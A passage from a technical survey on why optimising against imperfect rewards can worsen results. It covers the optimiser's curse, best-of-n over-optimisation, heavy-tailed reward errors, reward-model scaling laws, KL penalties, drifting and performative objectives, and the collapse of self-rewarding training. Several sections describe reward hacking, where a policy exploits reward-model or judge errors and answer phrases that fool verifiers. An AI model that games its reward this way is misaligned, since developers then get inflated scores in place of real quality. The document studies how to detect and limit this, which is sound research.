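The explanations are compatible, and they all imply that a rise in accuracy is weak evidence that a verifier works. Training the same model on random rewards is a useful comparison. In Lv's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing when the rewards for half of the questions were reversed, so its large gain when 40 per cent were reversed probably depended on the information that remained in the rewards. The comparison is more convincing on problems published after the model, because the model can't rely on answers it has seen.

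## Why can optimising harder make the result worse?

An output can score highly because it is good or because the score contains an error in its favour, and searching harder for high scores selects for both. If the errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, the chosen outputs still improve, but less than they would without the errors. The chosen outputs get worse if the largest errors tend to occur on bad outputs. The gains can also disappear entirely if a few errors are so large that quality no longer affects which outputs are chosen.

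### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the basic effect for a planner who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Suppose ten options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. With a hundred options, the highest averages 2.51. The chosen option is still worth 0, so the planner overestimates it by more, on average, when there are more options to search.

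The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their correction to that paper, give an average disappointment of 0.85 for three equal options, 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart, and 0.07 when they are three units apart. The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

If the true values also vary, with a normal distribution and the same variance as the errors, the best of ten scores averages 2.18, and half of that, 1.09, is real. The best of a hundred averages 3.55, of which 1.77 is real. Error-free scores would have given 1.54 and 2.51, so the errors reduce the gain by about 29 per cent in both cases. Choosing from a hundred options still gives a better result than choosing from ten. In general, the real share of the winner's advantage is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of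 the scores.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which shrinks each estimate towards the value expected beforehand and shrinks noisier estimates more. If all estimates are equally noisy, this removes the disappointment without changing which option is chosen, but if some are noisier than others, the choice can change. For example, suppose true values have mean 0 and variance 1. An estimate of 3 with error variance 3 shrinks to 0.75, while an estimate of 2 with error variance 1 shrinks to 1. An optimiser that uses only the raw estimates picks the first option and does worse on average.

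### Errors that favour bad outputs

The simplest way to optimise a language model against a reward is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how a useful score can fail under pressure. A model has three possible outputs. It gives A and B 49 per cent of the time each, and C 2 per cent of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, because the score also rewards an irrelevant feature that C has. The score ranks the two common outputs correctly and makes its mistake on the rare one. Applying best-of-n to this example gives:

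| n | C chosen | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 45% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The score rises throughout, but the true value rises only while selection is mainly removing B, then falls as C appears in more of the samples. From n = 19 onwards, selection gives a worse result than taking the first answer. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking. The answer phrases that fool automatic verifiers are another example.

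The errors don't have to be this contrived. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers are both normal, and correct answers score higher on average. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that accuracy still rises and then falls if the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, because the very highest scores then belong to wrong answers. It estimates that the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

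n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. With means one unit apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, that is about 7. If the second standard deviation is 1.2 instead, it is about 270,000, so the same kind of flaw could go unnoticed at any n that developers are likely to test.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that, under its assumptions about the scores, the true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

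### Heavy-tailed errors

Independent errors can also undo the gains from optimisation if they have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove several results about this case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, named after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They write the proxy reward, which training uses, as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error.

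Their main result assumes that, under the reference policy, the proxy reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean and the true value is light-tailed, so the extreme rewards come from the error. It also assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, which the model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Under these assumptions, for any reward M, however high, and any KL divergence ε, however small, some policy has an average proxy reward above M while staying within ε of the reference. The average of a light-tailed quantity can hardly change under so small a divergence, so the policy's average true value stays about the same. The result does not require the error to be independent of the true value.

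The proof takes outputs with rewards above a threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these rewards exceeds t, so the average reward rises by at least about c, whatever the threshold. The table shows the resulting penalty for c = 10 and two reward distributions, one where the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³ and one where it is e⁻ˣ. The average reward rises by about 15 in the first case and 10 in the second.

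| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

When the tail is heavy, rarer and more extreme outputs give the same gain with almost no penalty. Such outputs are so improbable to begin with under a light tail that moving to more extreme ones never reduces the penalty.

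This concerns which policies exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together, in which case the true value might grow too.

The light-tailed result, by contrast, requires independence. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as the KL weight β goes to zero. The last step of the printed proof assumes its conclusion, but a short argument works for tails as light as the normal distribution's. The best policy weights each output by exp(U/β), which equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Because X is independent of V, the second factor cancels out of the average of V. The policy therefore reaches the same true value as if it had trained on V itself with the same β, although selecting for X adds KL divergence.

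Kwa and colleagues also study a simpler kind of optimisation, which accepts only outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted outputs returns to the average for all outputs if the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail. This happens because a very high reward is then almost always due to a huge error, which is unrelated to the output's quality. The average can fall below that of all outputs only if the errors tend to raise the rewards of bad outputs more than those of good ones.

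Light-tailed errors can still undermine optimisation when their size depends on the output. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, the true value V is a standard normal variable, and the error is normal with standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The errors average zero for every value of V. If outputs are accepted only when V plus the error exceeds a high threshold, nearly all accepted outputs have V between −1 and 1, because large errors occur only in that range. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value of accepted outputs tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It actually tends to 1, since better outputs within that range need smaller errors to pass. The counterexample still works, because without the errors the average would grow without limit.

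### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

The few measurements suggest light tails on ordinary text. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B, an open reward model, to score 16,000 outputs of the chatbot Llama 2 7B, and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. For random strings of tokens, scores from a smaller reward model were also roughly normal, but the results with Starling were ambiguous.

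Random samples reveal little about very rare outputs, so they also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. The best one they found scored only about 2 units above average and was extremely improbable under Llama. A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from the original and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. This is the opposite of the heavy-tailed case, where a policy can gain a lot of reward with little KL divergence. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

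Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise describe common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on prompts like those the models were trained on, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. For one experiment, they had to transform the rewards to create heavy tails. Yet over-optimisation occurs with ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues conclude that dependence between error and quality is the more likely cause, although they can't rule out that some proprietary reward models have heavier tails.

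### The experiment of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the measurements that most later work builds on. Tracking true quality throughout training would have required an enormous number of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model from the GPT-3 series against each proxy and used the gold model to score its answers as training progressed.

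The gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and fitted these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − γd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − γ log d)

Here R is the gain in gold score, α describes the initial improvement and γ the decline. The first formula, chosen from data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is close to log n − 1, so increasing it much requires a very large increase in n. By the formula, a curve that peaks at n = 100 falls back to its starting level only at about n = 5 million. Reinforcement learning has no similar built-in limit on how fast the divergence grows, and in these experiments it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

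Larger proxies gave higher peaks and slower declines. For reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for all sizes, and only γ shrank as the proxy grew. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered surprisingly little, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

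Independent normal errors can't explain these curves, because they would make the gold score rise steadily with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

### What later work confirms and revises

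Quality can also rise and then fall without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve used for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with quality judged by GPT-4. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse, so length does not fully explain it. The pattern also extends beyond text. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which selects among n candidate actions for a robot, larger n increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too high.

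Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, each answer's true reward is an independent normal variable, and the designer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K. The best attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Further optimisation can help until K reaches about log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Past that point the comparisons contain no more useful information. Only more data can raise the limit, and it rises very slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √log M by only 40 per cent.

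They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in peak gold score, while a formula based on √M explained 80 per cent. It fitted almost as well when randomness in the labelling reversed 33.6 per cent of the labels, although plain log M then fitted slightly better for that proxy. The theory sets an upper limit on the gain but does not predict a decline. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, so they do not show whether the formula holds when a policy is trained.

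Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies using language models as judges that compare two stories and name the better one. They confirm that a large judge is useful, even one larger than the policy. Two of their other results differ from what one might have expected in 2022.

First, training against a more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight comparisons, judges that answered directly led to policies with higher peak gold ratings. One reasoning judge led to a better policy when it was partway through its own training, at 79.2 per cent accuracy, than it did at 82.3 per cent. A fixed test set measures a judge's average error on ordinary outputs, but the result of optimisation depends on the judge's errors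 on the outputs the policy is moving towards.

Second, larger policies declined sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the two smallest policies were still near their peak when training ended at about 460 steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion one around step 130. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier work in which more capable agents often got higher proxy rewards and lower true ones. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues did not establish why the decline came earlier.

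The gold model is a somewhat weak stand-in for human readers. It learned from Reddit votes and belongs to the same model family as the judges. It also answers directly, which could favour the judges that do the same. A different judge preferred the stories from direct-answer training in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. In one highly rated run, 94 per cent of the stories began with the same line, so the policy may have been exploiting the gold model as well.

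### Do early stopping and KL penalties prevent the decline?

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. The policy settled closer to its starting point, but its gold score at any given distance was no better than without the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

In the example with outputs A, B and C, the best policy under a KL penalty has an average true value of 0.86 at β = 0.04, 0.78 at β = 0.01 and 0.55 at β = 0.005. At β = 0.04, training can continue indefinitely without a decline, because the optimum is good. At β = 0.005, the optimum is worse than the untrained model, and the penalty only slows the policy's approach to it. A penalty therefore prevents over-optimisation if β is large enough relative to the errors in the reward, and otherwise only delays it.

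Too strong a penalty can also make the result worse. Raychev and colleagues tried five values of β between 0.1 and 0.002 in online DPO, which trains on fresh pairs of the policy's own answers. The smallest gave the highest peak gold rating, 1,122 compared with 357 for the largest. The runs lasted only 260 steps, so ratings could still fall later, but over that period a strong penalty prevented far more improvement than decline.

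Other penalties may make better use of the same reward model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises large gradients instead of distance from the reference. This worked better than a tuned KL penalty, particularly with weak reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of unusual answers before choosing the best of n, and reports that quality kept improving over the range of n where it declined under ordinary selection. Both methods change which outputs the optimiser prefers, so they could raise peak quality as well as delay the decline.

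Heavy tails require a different measure of distance. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average of π/π_ref, whereas the KL divergence averages the logarithms, so the Rényi divergence gives much more weight to a rare output whose probability has risen enormously. In the heavy-tailed example, the Rényi divergence rises from 9 to 16 as the threshold goes from 100 to 100,000, while the KL divergence falls almost to zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, limiting the Rényi divergence also limits how far the proxy reward can rise. They prove a similar limit for best-of-n, whose reward grows at most in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ). These results bound the proxy reward but don't guarantee any gain in true value.

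Collecting new human judgements addresses the cause of over-optimisation, because a new reward model can be trained on the outputs that the old one overrated. If Gao and colleagues' coefficients stayed the same in every round, training in k rounds, each with a new reward model, would move the peak k times as far out. This estimate is probably optimistic, since the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains with each round.

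Early stopping needs a measure of quality other than the proxy, because the proxy's score usually keeps rising after quality peaks. If that measure is noisy, using it to choose the best of many saved versions brings back the optimiser's curse, so the chosen version's rating will be somewhat too high. Developers also cannot safely copy the stopping point from a smaller model. In Raychev and colleagues' runs with the reasoning judge, a schedule that suited the 1.7-billion-parameter policy would have trained the 8-billion-parameter one for more than 300 steps past its peak.

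## What happens when the objective moves while the model learns?

In the cases so far, the best parameters stayed fixed, even if errors in the score made them hard to find. They can also move during training because the world changes, people react to the model, or the model computes its own training targets. If the optimum moves for outside reasons, training only has to follow it, but if it depends on the model, training can reach a worse solution or collapse.

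### Following an optimum that drifts

Take the parabola with curvature λ and gradient noise of variance s², and let its minimum take a random step of mean zero and variance q after every update. Each update multiplies the distance between parameter and minimum by 1 − ηλ, while the noise adds variance η²s² and the drift adds q. The variance of the distance therefore settles at

V = (η²s² + q) / (ηλ(2 − ηλ)) ≈ ηs²/(2λ) + q/(2ηλ)

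where the approximation holds for small ηλ. The first term is the stationary variance for a fixed minimum. The second comes from the parameter's lag behind the moving one, and it grows as the learning rate shrinks. Vlaski, Rizk and Sayed (2020), in *Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners*, derive the same two terms for linear regression and similar ones for more general losses. The table uses s² = 1, q = 0.0001 and λ = 1.

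| Learning rate η | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.0505 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.0505 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The total error is smallest when the two errors are equal, at η = √(q/s²), which is 0.01 here. Shrinking the learning rate to zero is the standard way to reach a fixed minimum, but it is wrong for a moving one. With a rate of 1/t, the parameter becomes the average of all past readings, most of which were taken when the minimum was somewhere else. Its mean squared error is about qt/3, which is 0.33 after 10,000 steps and 33 after a million.

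Some decay of the learning rate still helps at the start. From a distance of 10, a constant rate of 0.01 needs about 460 steps to bring the squared distance down to 0.01, and larger steps would cover most of that distance sooner. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, analyse a schedule that starts high and moves halfway towards the best constant rate at each stage. They prove that when the drift is small relative to the noise, this schedule gets close to the best attainable error faster than the constant rate does. When the drift is large, the best constant rate is already about as high as stability allows, so the schedule cannot start much higher.

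The best rate also depends on the kind of drift. If the minimum moves by the same amount δ at every step, the parameter trails it by δ/(ηλ), so the squared error from drift grows as 1/η² instead of 1/η. With δ = 0.01, the typical step in the table, a learning rate of 0.01 leaves the parameter one unit behind. The best rate for this drift is about 0.07, and even then the mean squared error is about 0.055.

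Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one, tends to increase the lag. Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026) prove in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* that past gradients become stale when the minimum moves, and that the penalty in their error bound grows without limit as the momentum parameter approaches 1. The effect can be small at ordinary settings. On the parabola with random drift, momentum of 0.9 raises the drift error by about 10 per cent if the learning rate is adjusted to keep the same long-run speed of 0.01. Momentum of 0.99 nearly doubles it. The noise error barely changes in either case, so momentum brings no benefit to offset the lag.

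In practice, nobody knows the drift and the noise in advance. Khodadadian (2026), in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, runs several learners with different learning rates and combines their estimates, giving more weight to those that have recently been accurate. The combined error is at most that of the best learner plus a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of learners. Comparing the learners requires additional unbiased readings of the moving target. Khodadadian also proves that, for one parameter with Gaussian noise and a moderate amount of drift, no method can beat a well-chosen fixed learning rate by more than a constant factor, even if it can use later readings. The factor in the proof is about 8,000, so the result describes how the error scales, not its actual size.

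These formulas quantify the lag that Glukhov expects when conditions change faster than an agent can learn. On the parabola, the lowest attainable variance is s√q/λ, so some error remains at any speed of change, and using four times as much data per step only halves this variance. Glukhov also argues that an agent that detects change mainly through its rewards must never stop exploring, even though exploring means giving up some reward. A constant learning rate involves a similar tradeoff, because it lets training follow the moving minimum but also causes fluctuations. He is also concerned about change that nobody has anticipated or can measure. Tuning the learning rate doesn't address this, because the best rate depends on an estimate of the drift.

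### When the data respond to the model

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. In their framework, deploying a model with parameters θ produces data from a distribution D(θ). Developers usually respond by retraining. They deploy a model, collect the resulting data, find the parameters with the lowest loss on that data, and repeat.

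Suppose the loss is θ²/2 − θz, and the data z average 1 + 0.25θ once a model with parameter θ is in use. For data with average m, the loss is lowest at θ = m, so each round of retraining gives

θₖ₊₁ = 1 + 0.25θₖ

Starting from 0, the parameter goes to 1, 1.25, 1.31 and 1.33, where it stays. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable, because the model is the best one for the data it produces.

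The stable point is not the best choice. Including the response of the data, the average loss is

θ²/2 − θ(1 + 0.25θ) = 0.25θ² − θ

which is lowest at θ = 2. The loss there is −1, compared with −0.89 at the stable point. Retraining cannot find this optimum because each round treats the latest data as fixed. Even if the developer started at θ = 2, the data would average 1.5 and the next round would move the parameter to 1.5. The result is a shift, so neither more data nor a smaller learning rate removes it.

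Retraining with single gradient steps leads to the same stable point. The feedback also weakens the pull towards that point, since the average gradient is 0.75θ − 1 instead of θ − 1. With noisy gradients and a small learning rate, the stationary variance is therefore a third larger than without feedback.

Perdomo and colleagues' condition for convergence limits how strongly the data may respond. Let a change of size Δ in the parameters move the data distribution by at most εΔ, measured by how far the data points have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of movement in the data, it changes by at most LεΔ. With curvature of at least λ, this moves the minimum by at most LεΔ/λ. Each round therefore makes a smaller change than the last if

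εL/λ < 1

and retraining converges to a single stable point. The theorem also requires the gradient to change no faster than L as the parameters change. In the example, L and λ are both 1 and ε is 0.25, so each change is a quarter of the previous one.

If any of the assumptions fails, retraining can fail to converge. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts one number between 0 and 1, where the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Predictions can also alternate if the loss has no curvature, however slightly they affect the data.

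Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable point is close to the optimum if the data respond weakly to the model, the loss is strongly curved, and the loss doesn't depend too steeply on the data. In the example, with θ limited to values between 0 and 2, the distance is 0.67 and their bound is 1. But if the data averaged 1 + 0.6θ and θ had no limit, retraining would still converge, to 2.5, while the true loss, −0.1θ² − θ, would keep falling as θ increased, so there would be no optimum.

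*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds. For example, if the data have mean 1 − 1.2θ, where θ is the model's parameter, ordinary retraining overshoots further each time, taking θ from 0 to 1, −0.2, 1.24 and −0.49. Combining the data from the last two rounds in equal parts makes θ settle at 0.45. This does not work if the mean is 1 + 1.2θ, because θ then keeps moving further in one direction and older data only slow it down.

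Outside change and feedback can also occur together. Cutler and colleagues show that their tracking guarantees carry over to this case, but training then follows the moving stable point rather than the moving optimum.

### Value estimates that serve as their own targets

In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the total reward that a policy can expect from it onwards, with each further step reducing the weight of a reward by a discount factor γ. Waiting to see the whole total takes time and gives noisy targets. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead moves the estimate V of a state's value towards

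reward + γ × V(next state)

so part of the target is another of the model's own estimates, which changes as the model learns.

For a single state that always leads back to itself, with an average reward of 1 and a discount factor γ of 0.25, the target is 1 + 0.25V, where V is the current value estimate. This is the same equation as in the retraining example, and the estimate again converges to 1.33, but here that is the correct answer because the discounted rewards, 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + ..., add up to 1.33. When every state has its own estimate, errors in the next state's value are multiplied by γ in the target, so a full round of exact updates shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size.

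Errors in the reward matter more when the discount factor is close to 1. In the single-state example, the average TD step is proportional to 1 − (1 − γ)V, so 1 − γ acts as the curvature. With γ = 0.99 the curvature is 0.01, and a constant bias of 0.1 in the reward shifts the value by 10. The algorithm itself can introduce such a bias if its target uses the highest of several noisy estimates, as in Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best action.

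The correct values move when the rewards, the environment or the policy changes. Khodadadian applies his tracking bound to this case. He assumes a separate estimate for every state, a simulator that can sample from any state, and a long-run distribution over states that stays fixed when the environment changes.

TD learning can diverge when three conditions coincide, a combination that Sutton and Barto named the deadly triad. The states share parameters, the targets depend on the model's own estimates, and training updates the states in different proportions from those in which the policy visits them. In a standard example, state A leads to state B, and the episode then ends without any reward. The model has one parameter w and estimates the values as w for A and 2w for B, so w = 0 is exactly right. An update at A gives

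w ← w + η(γ × 2w − w) = w(1 + η(2γ − 1))

which moves w away from zero whenever γ exceeds ½. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, w grows by 8 per cent per update, or about 2,200-fold in 100 updates, although the rewards contain no noise at all.

An update at B reduces w by 4ηw, because the correct target there is zero. If training follows the policy, it updates both states equally often and w converges. With γ = 0.9, w diverges only if training updates B less than a fifth as often as A, so training can diverge under the triad but does not always. Using separate parameters for the two states would prevent the divergence, as would using the actual total reward as the target. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that TD learning converges when the estimates are linear in the parameters and training visits the states as often as the policy does.

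Many programs compute the targets from an older copy of the parameters and refresh that copy occasionally. This steadies the targets between refreshes, but w can still grow without bound. If training at A alone fits each set of targets exactly, every refresh multiplies w by 2γ, or 1.8.

### Rewards from the model's own answers

Language models can also supply their own rewards, which removes the need for answer keys and human judges. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two main types of these rewards. Majority voting samples several answers to a question and rewards those that match the most common one. Confidence rewards favour answers that the model gives a high probability, or writes with little uncertainty about the next word. Both assume that the answers a model prefers are usually right.

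He and colleagues argue that all these methods sharpen the model's initial preferences instead of adding knowledge. The effect is easy to calculate if the reward is the log-probability of the whole answer and a KL penalty with weight β keeps the policy near its starting point. For β above 1, the best policy is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β − 1))

and for β of 1 or less, it always gives the answer that was most likely at the start. The table shows the result for a model that begins with three possible answers.

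| KL weight β | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| 1.2 | 95% | 4% | under 1% |
| 1 or less | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Training removes the model's mistakes on this question if A is correct, but it removes the right answer if B is correct. Several methods divide the log-probability by n, the number of tokens in the answer. This lowers the threshold from 1 to 1/n, so even a weak penalty can keep the policy from becoming certain.

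Average accuracy can rise even as a model loses the ability to solve some questions. Suppose that on 60 per cent of questions, a model gives the correct answer 50 per cent of the time, more often than any other answer. On the rest, it gives the correct answer 30 per cent of the time and a particular wrong answer 50 per cent of the time. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, average accuracy rises from 42 to 60 per cent, but the model can no longer solve the other 40 per cent of questions in any number of attempts. One study that Gupta and Joshi review found a similar pattern across three models. After majority-vote training, the models lost the ability to solve 21.6 per cent of problems and newly solved only 0.7 per cent, while accuracy at the first attempt stayed the same or rose.

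The rewards measure only agreement or confidence, so a policy that gives the same answer to every question can score as highly as one that solves them all. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, accuracy fell from 44 to 2.4 per cent while the training reward rose. Sharpening the answers to each question separately would not make accuracy collapse completely.

He et al. found that every self-generated reward they tested first improved the models and then made them worse. The method affected only the timing of this collapse, which depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness. According to Gupta and Joshi, even the most stable settings collapsed by about 1,000 steps. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. He et al. propose using the number of steps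 before collapse as a quick test of how much a model would gain from ordinary reinforcement learning.

Training on small sets of questions gave better results, particularly when they were the same questions the model had to answer. Zuo and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 as test-time reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi report that it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent. As with MATH-500, the model may have seen the problems before, so the size of the gain is uncertain. He and colleagues found that small sets avoided collapse even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong, possibly because training on a few questions changes the policy too little to spoil its other answers.

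At the start of Zuo and colleagues' training, only 37 per cent of the majority answers were correct, yet 92 per cent of the rewards were. When a model's wrong answers are scattered, few of them match the wrong majority, so most correctly get zero reward. But training can still reinforce only wrong answers. If the most common answer is wrong and makes up 10 per cent of the sample, as many as 90 per cent of the wrong answers can get the right reward, while the only answers rewarded are wrong. J is negative for such a question, and any improvement on it has to come from what the model learns on other questions.

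Confidence rewards can be scored with the current model or with a frozen copy. In theory, a frozen copy limits the sharpening, because its preferences don't strengthen as the policy changes. But in one experiment, the policy learned to exploit a frozen copy after about 100 steps, while scoring with the current model remained stable for all 150 steps. Longer runs elsewhere collapsed with the current model too, and Gupta and Joshi consider the disagreement unresolved.

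A small amount of outside checking made a large difference in several of the reviewed studies. One method rewarded the majority answer only if a formal proof checker confirmed it, and it averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for correct rewards. Another used correct labels for 20 per cent of the problems, which prevented collapse when the method selected those problems but not when they were picked at random. Techniques without any outside information delayed collapse but couldn't correct a consistently wrong majority.

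He and colleagues also tested self-verification, where the model checks its answers using a procedure that is easier than finding them. Performance kept improving without the collapse they had seen with votes and confidence, although they describe this evidence as preliminary. The advantage depends on the task, because the check must be able to reject an answer even when the model assigns it high probability.

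## Can training take account of doubt about its objective?

A designer who doubts the training objective can write down several candidate objectives and give each a probability. If a learner minimises expected loss and gets no further information about which candidate is right, the result is the same as training on the probability-weighted average of the candidates. A method can do better only if it gives bad outcomes more weight than the average does, or if it uses further information about the errors.

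### The average and the worst case

Suppose that the intended loss is (θ − 1)² with probability 0.8 and (θ + 1)² with probability 0.2. The expected loss is

0.8(θ − 1)² + 0.2(θ + 1)² = (θ − 0.6)² + 0.64

The doubt only adds the constant 0.64 to the expected loss, so it doesn't change the gradient. Training therefore converges to θ = 0.6, just as it would if the designer were sure that the loss was (θ − 0.6)². A more cautious designer could minimise the larger of the two losses, which gives θ = 0.

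| Objective | θ | Loss if (θ − 1)² is right | Loss if (θ + 1)² is right | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier candidate only | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.16 | 2.56 | 0.64 |
| Worst case | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The average objective leads to a loss of 2.56 one time in five. The worst-case objective never leads to a loss above 1, but in the likelier case it gives a loss of 1 instead of 0.16. It also does not depend on the probabilities, so it would give θ = 0 even if the second candidate had a one-in-a-million chance.

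Adding a constant to one loss can also change the worst-case choice, although it doesn't change the choice that minimizes the average. For example, adding 3 to the second loss leaves the average's minimum at θ = 0.6 but moves the worst-case choice to −0.75. Human preferences determine rewards only up to a constant, so anyone making a worst-case comparison of several learned rewards has to fix each reward's zero point first.

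### Robust optimisation

Planning against the worst case is called robust optimisation. In the version that Goerigk and Kurtz (2020), in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, give for uncertain objectives, the planner has a set U of possible cost vectors c and looks for the plan x that achieves

min over x of [max over c in U of cᵀx]

The planner needs only the set, without probabilities, so the result depends heavily on what the set contains. Goerigk and Kurtz warn that a set built from all past observations can make plans too pessimistic, because some observations are outliers. In the example above, adding a third candidate loss, (θ + 5)², would move the worst-case choice from 0 to −2, where the loss under the likeliest candidate is 9. To avoid this, they train a neural network to recognise ordinary observations and leave the anomalous ones out of U. On random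 data and realistic traffic data, the resulting plans often performed better than those from two other ways of building the set.

Distributionally robust optimisation applies the same idea to the weights of the training examples. It minimises the highest average loss that any reweighting could produce, after subtracting a penalty for weights that are far from equal. Fidon, Ourselin and Vercauteren (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling*, show that with a KL penalty of weight β, the worst reweighting gives example i a weight proportional to

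exp(Lᵢ/β)

where Lᵢ is its current loss. A large β gives nearly equal weights, and a small one concentrates on the hardest examples. Applied to the two candidate losses, starting from weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the same formula gives θ = 0.44 at β = 4 and θ = 0.23 at β = 1, between the average and the worst case.

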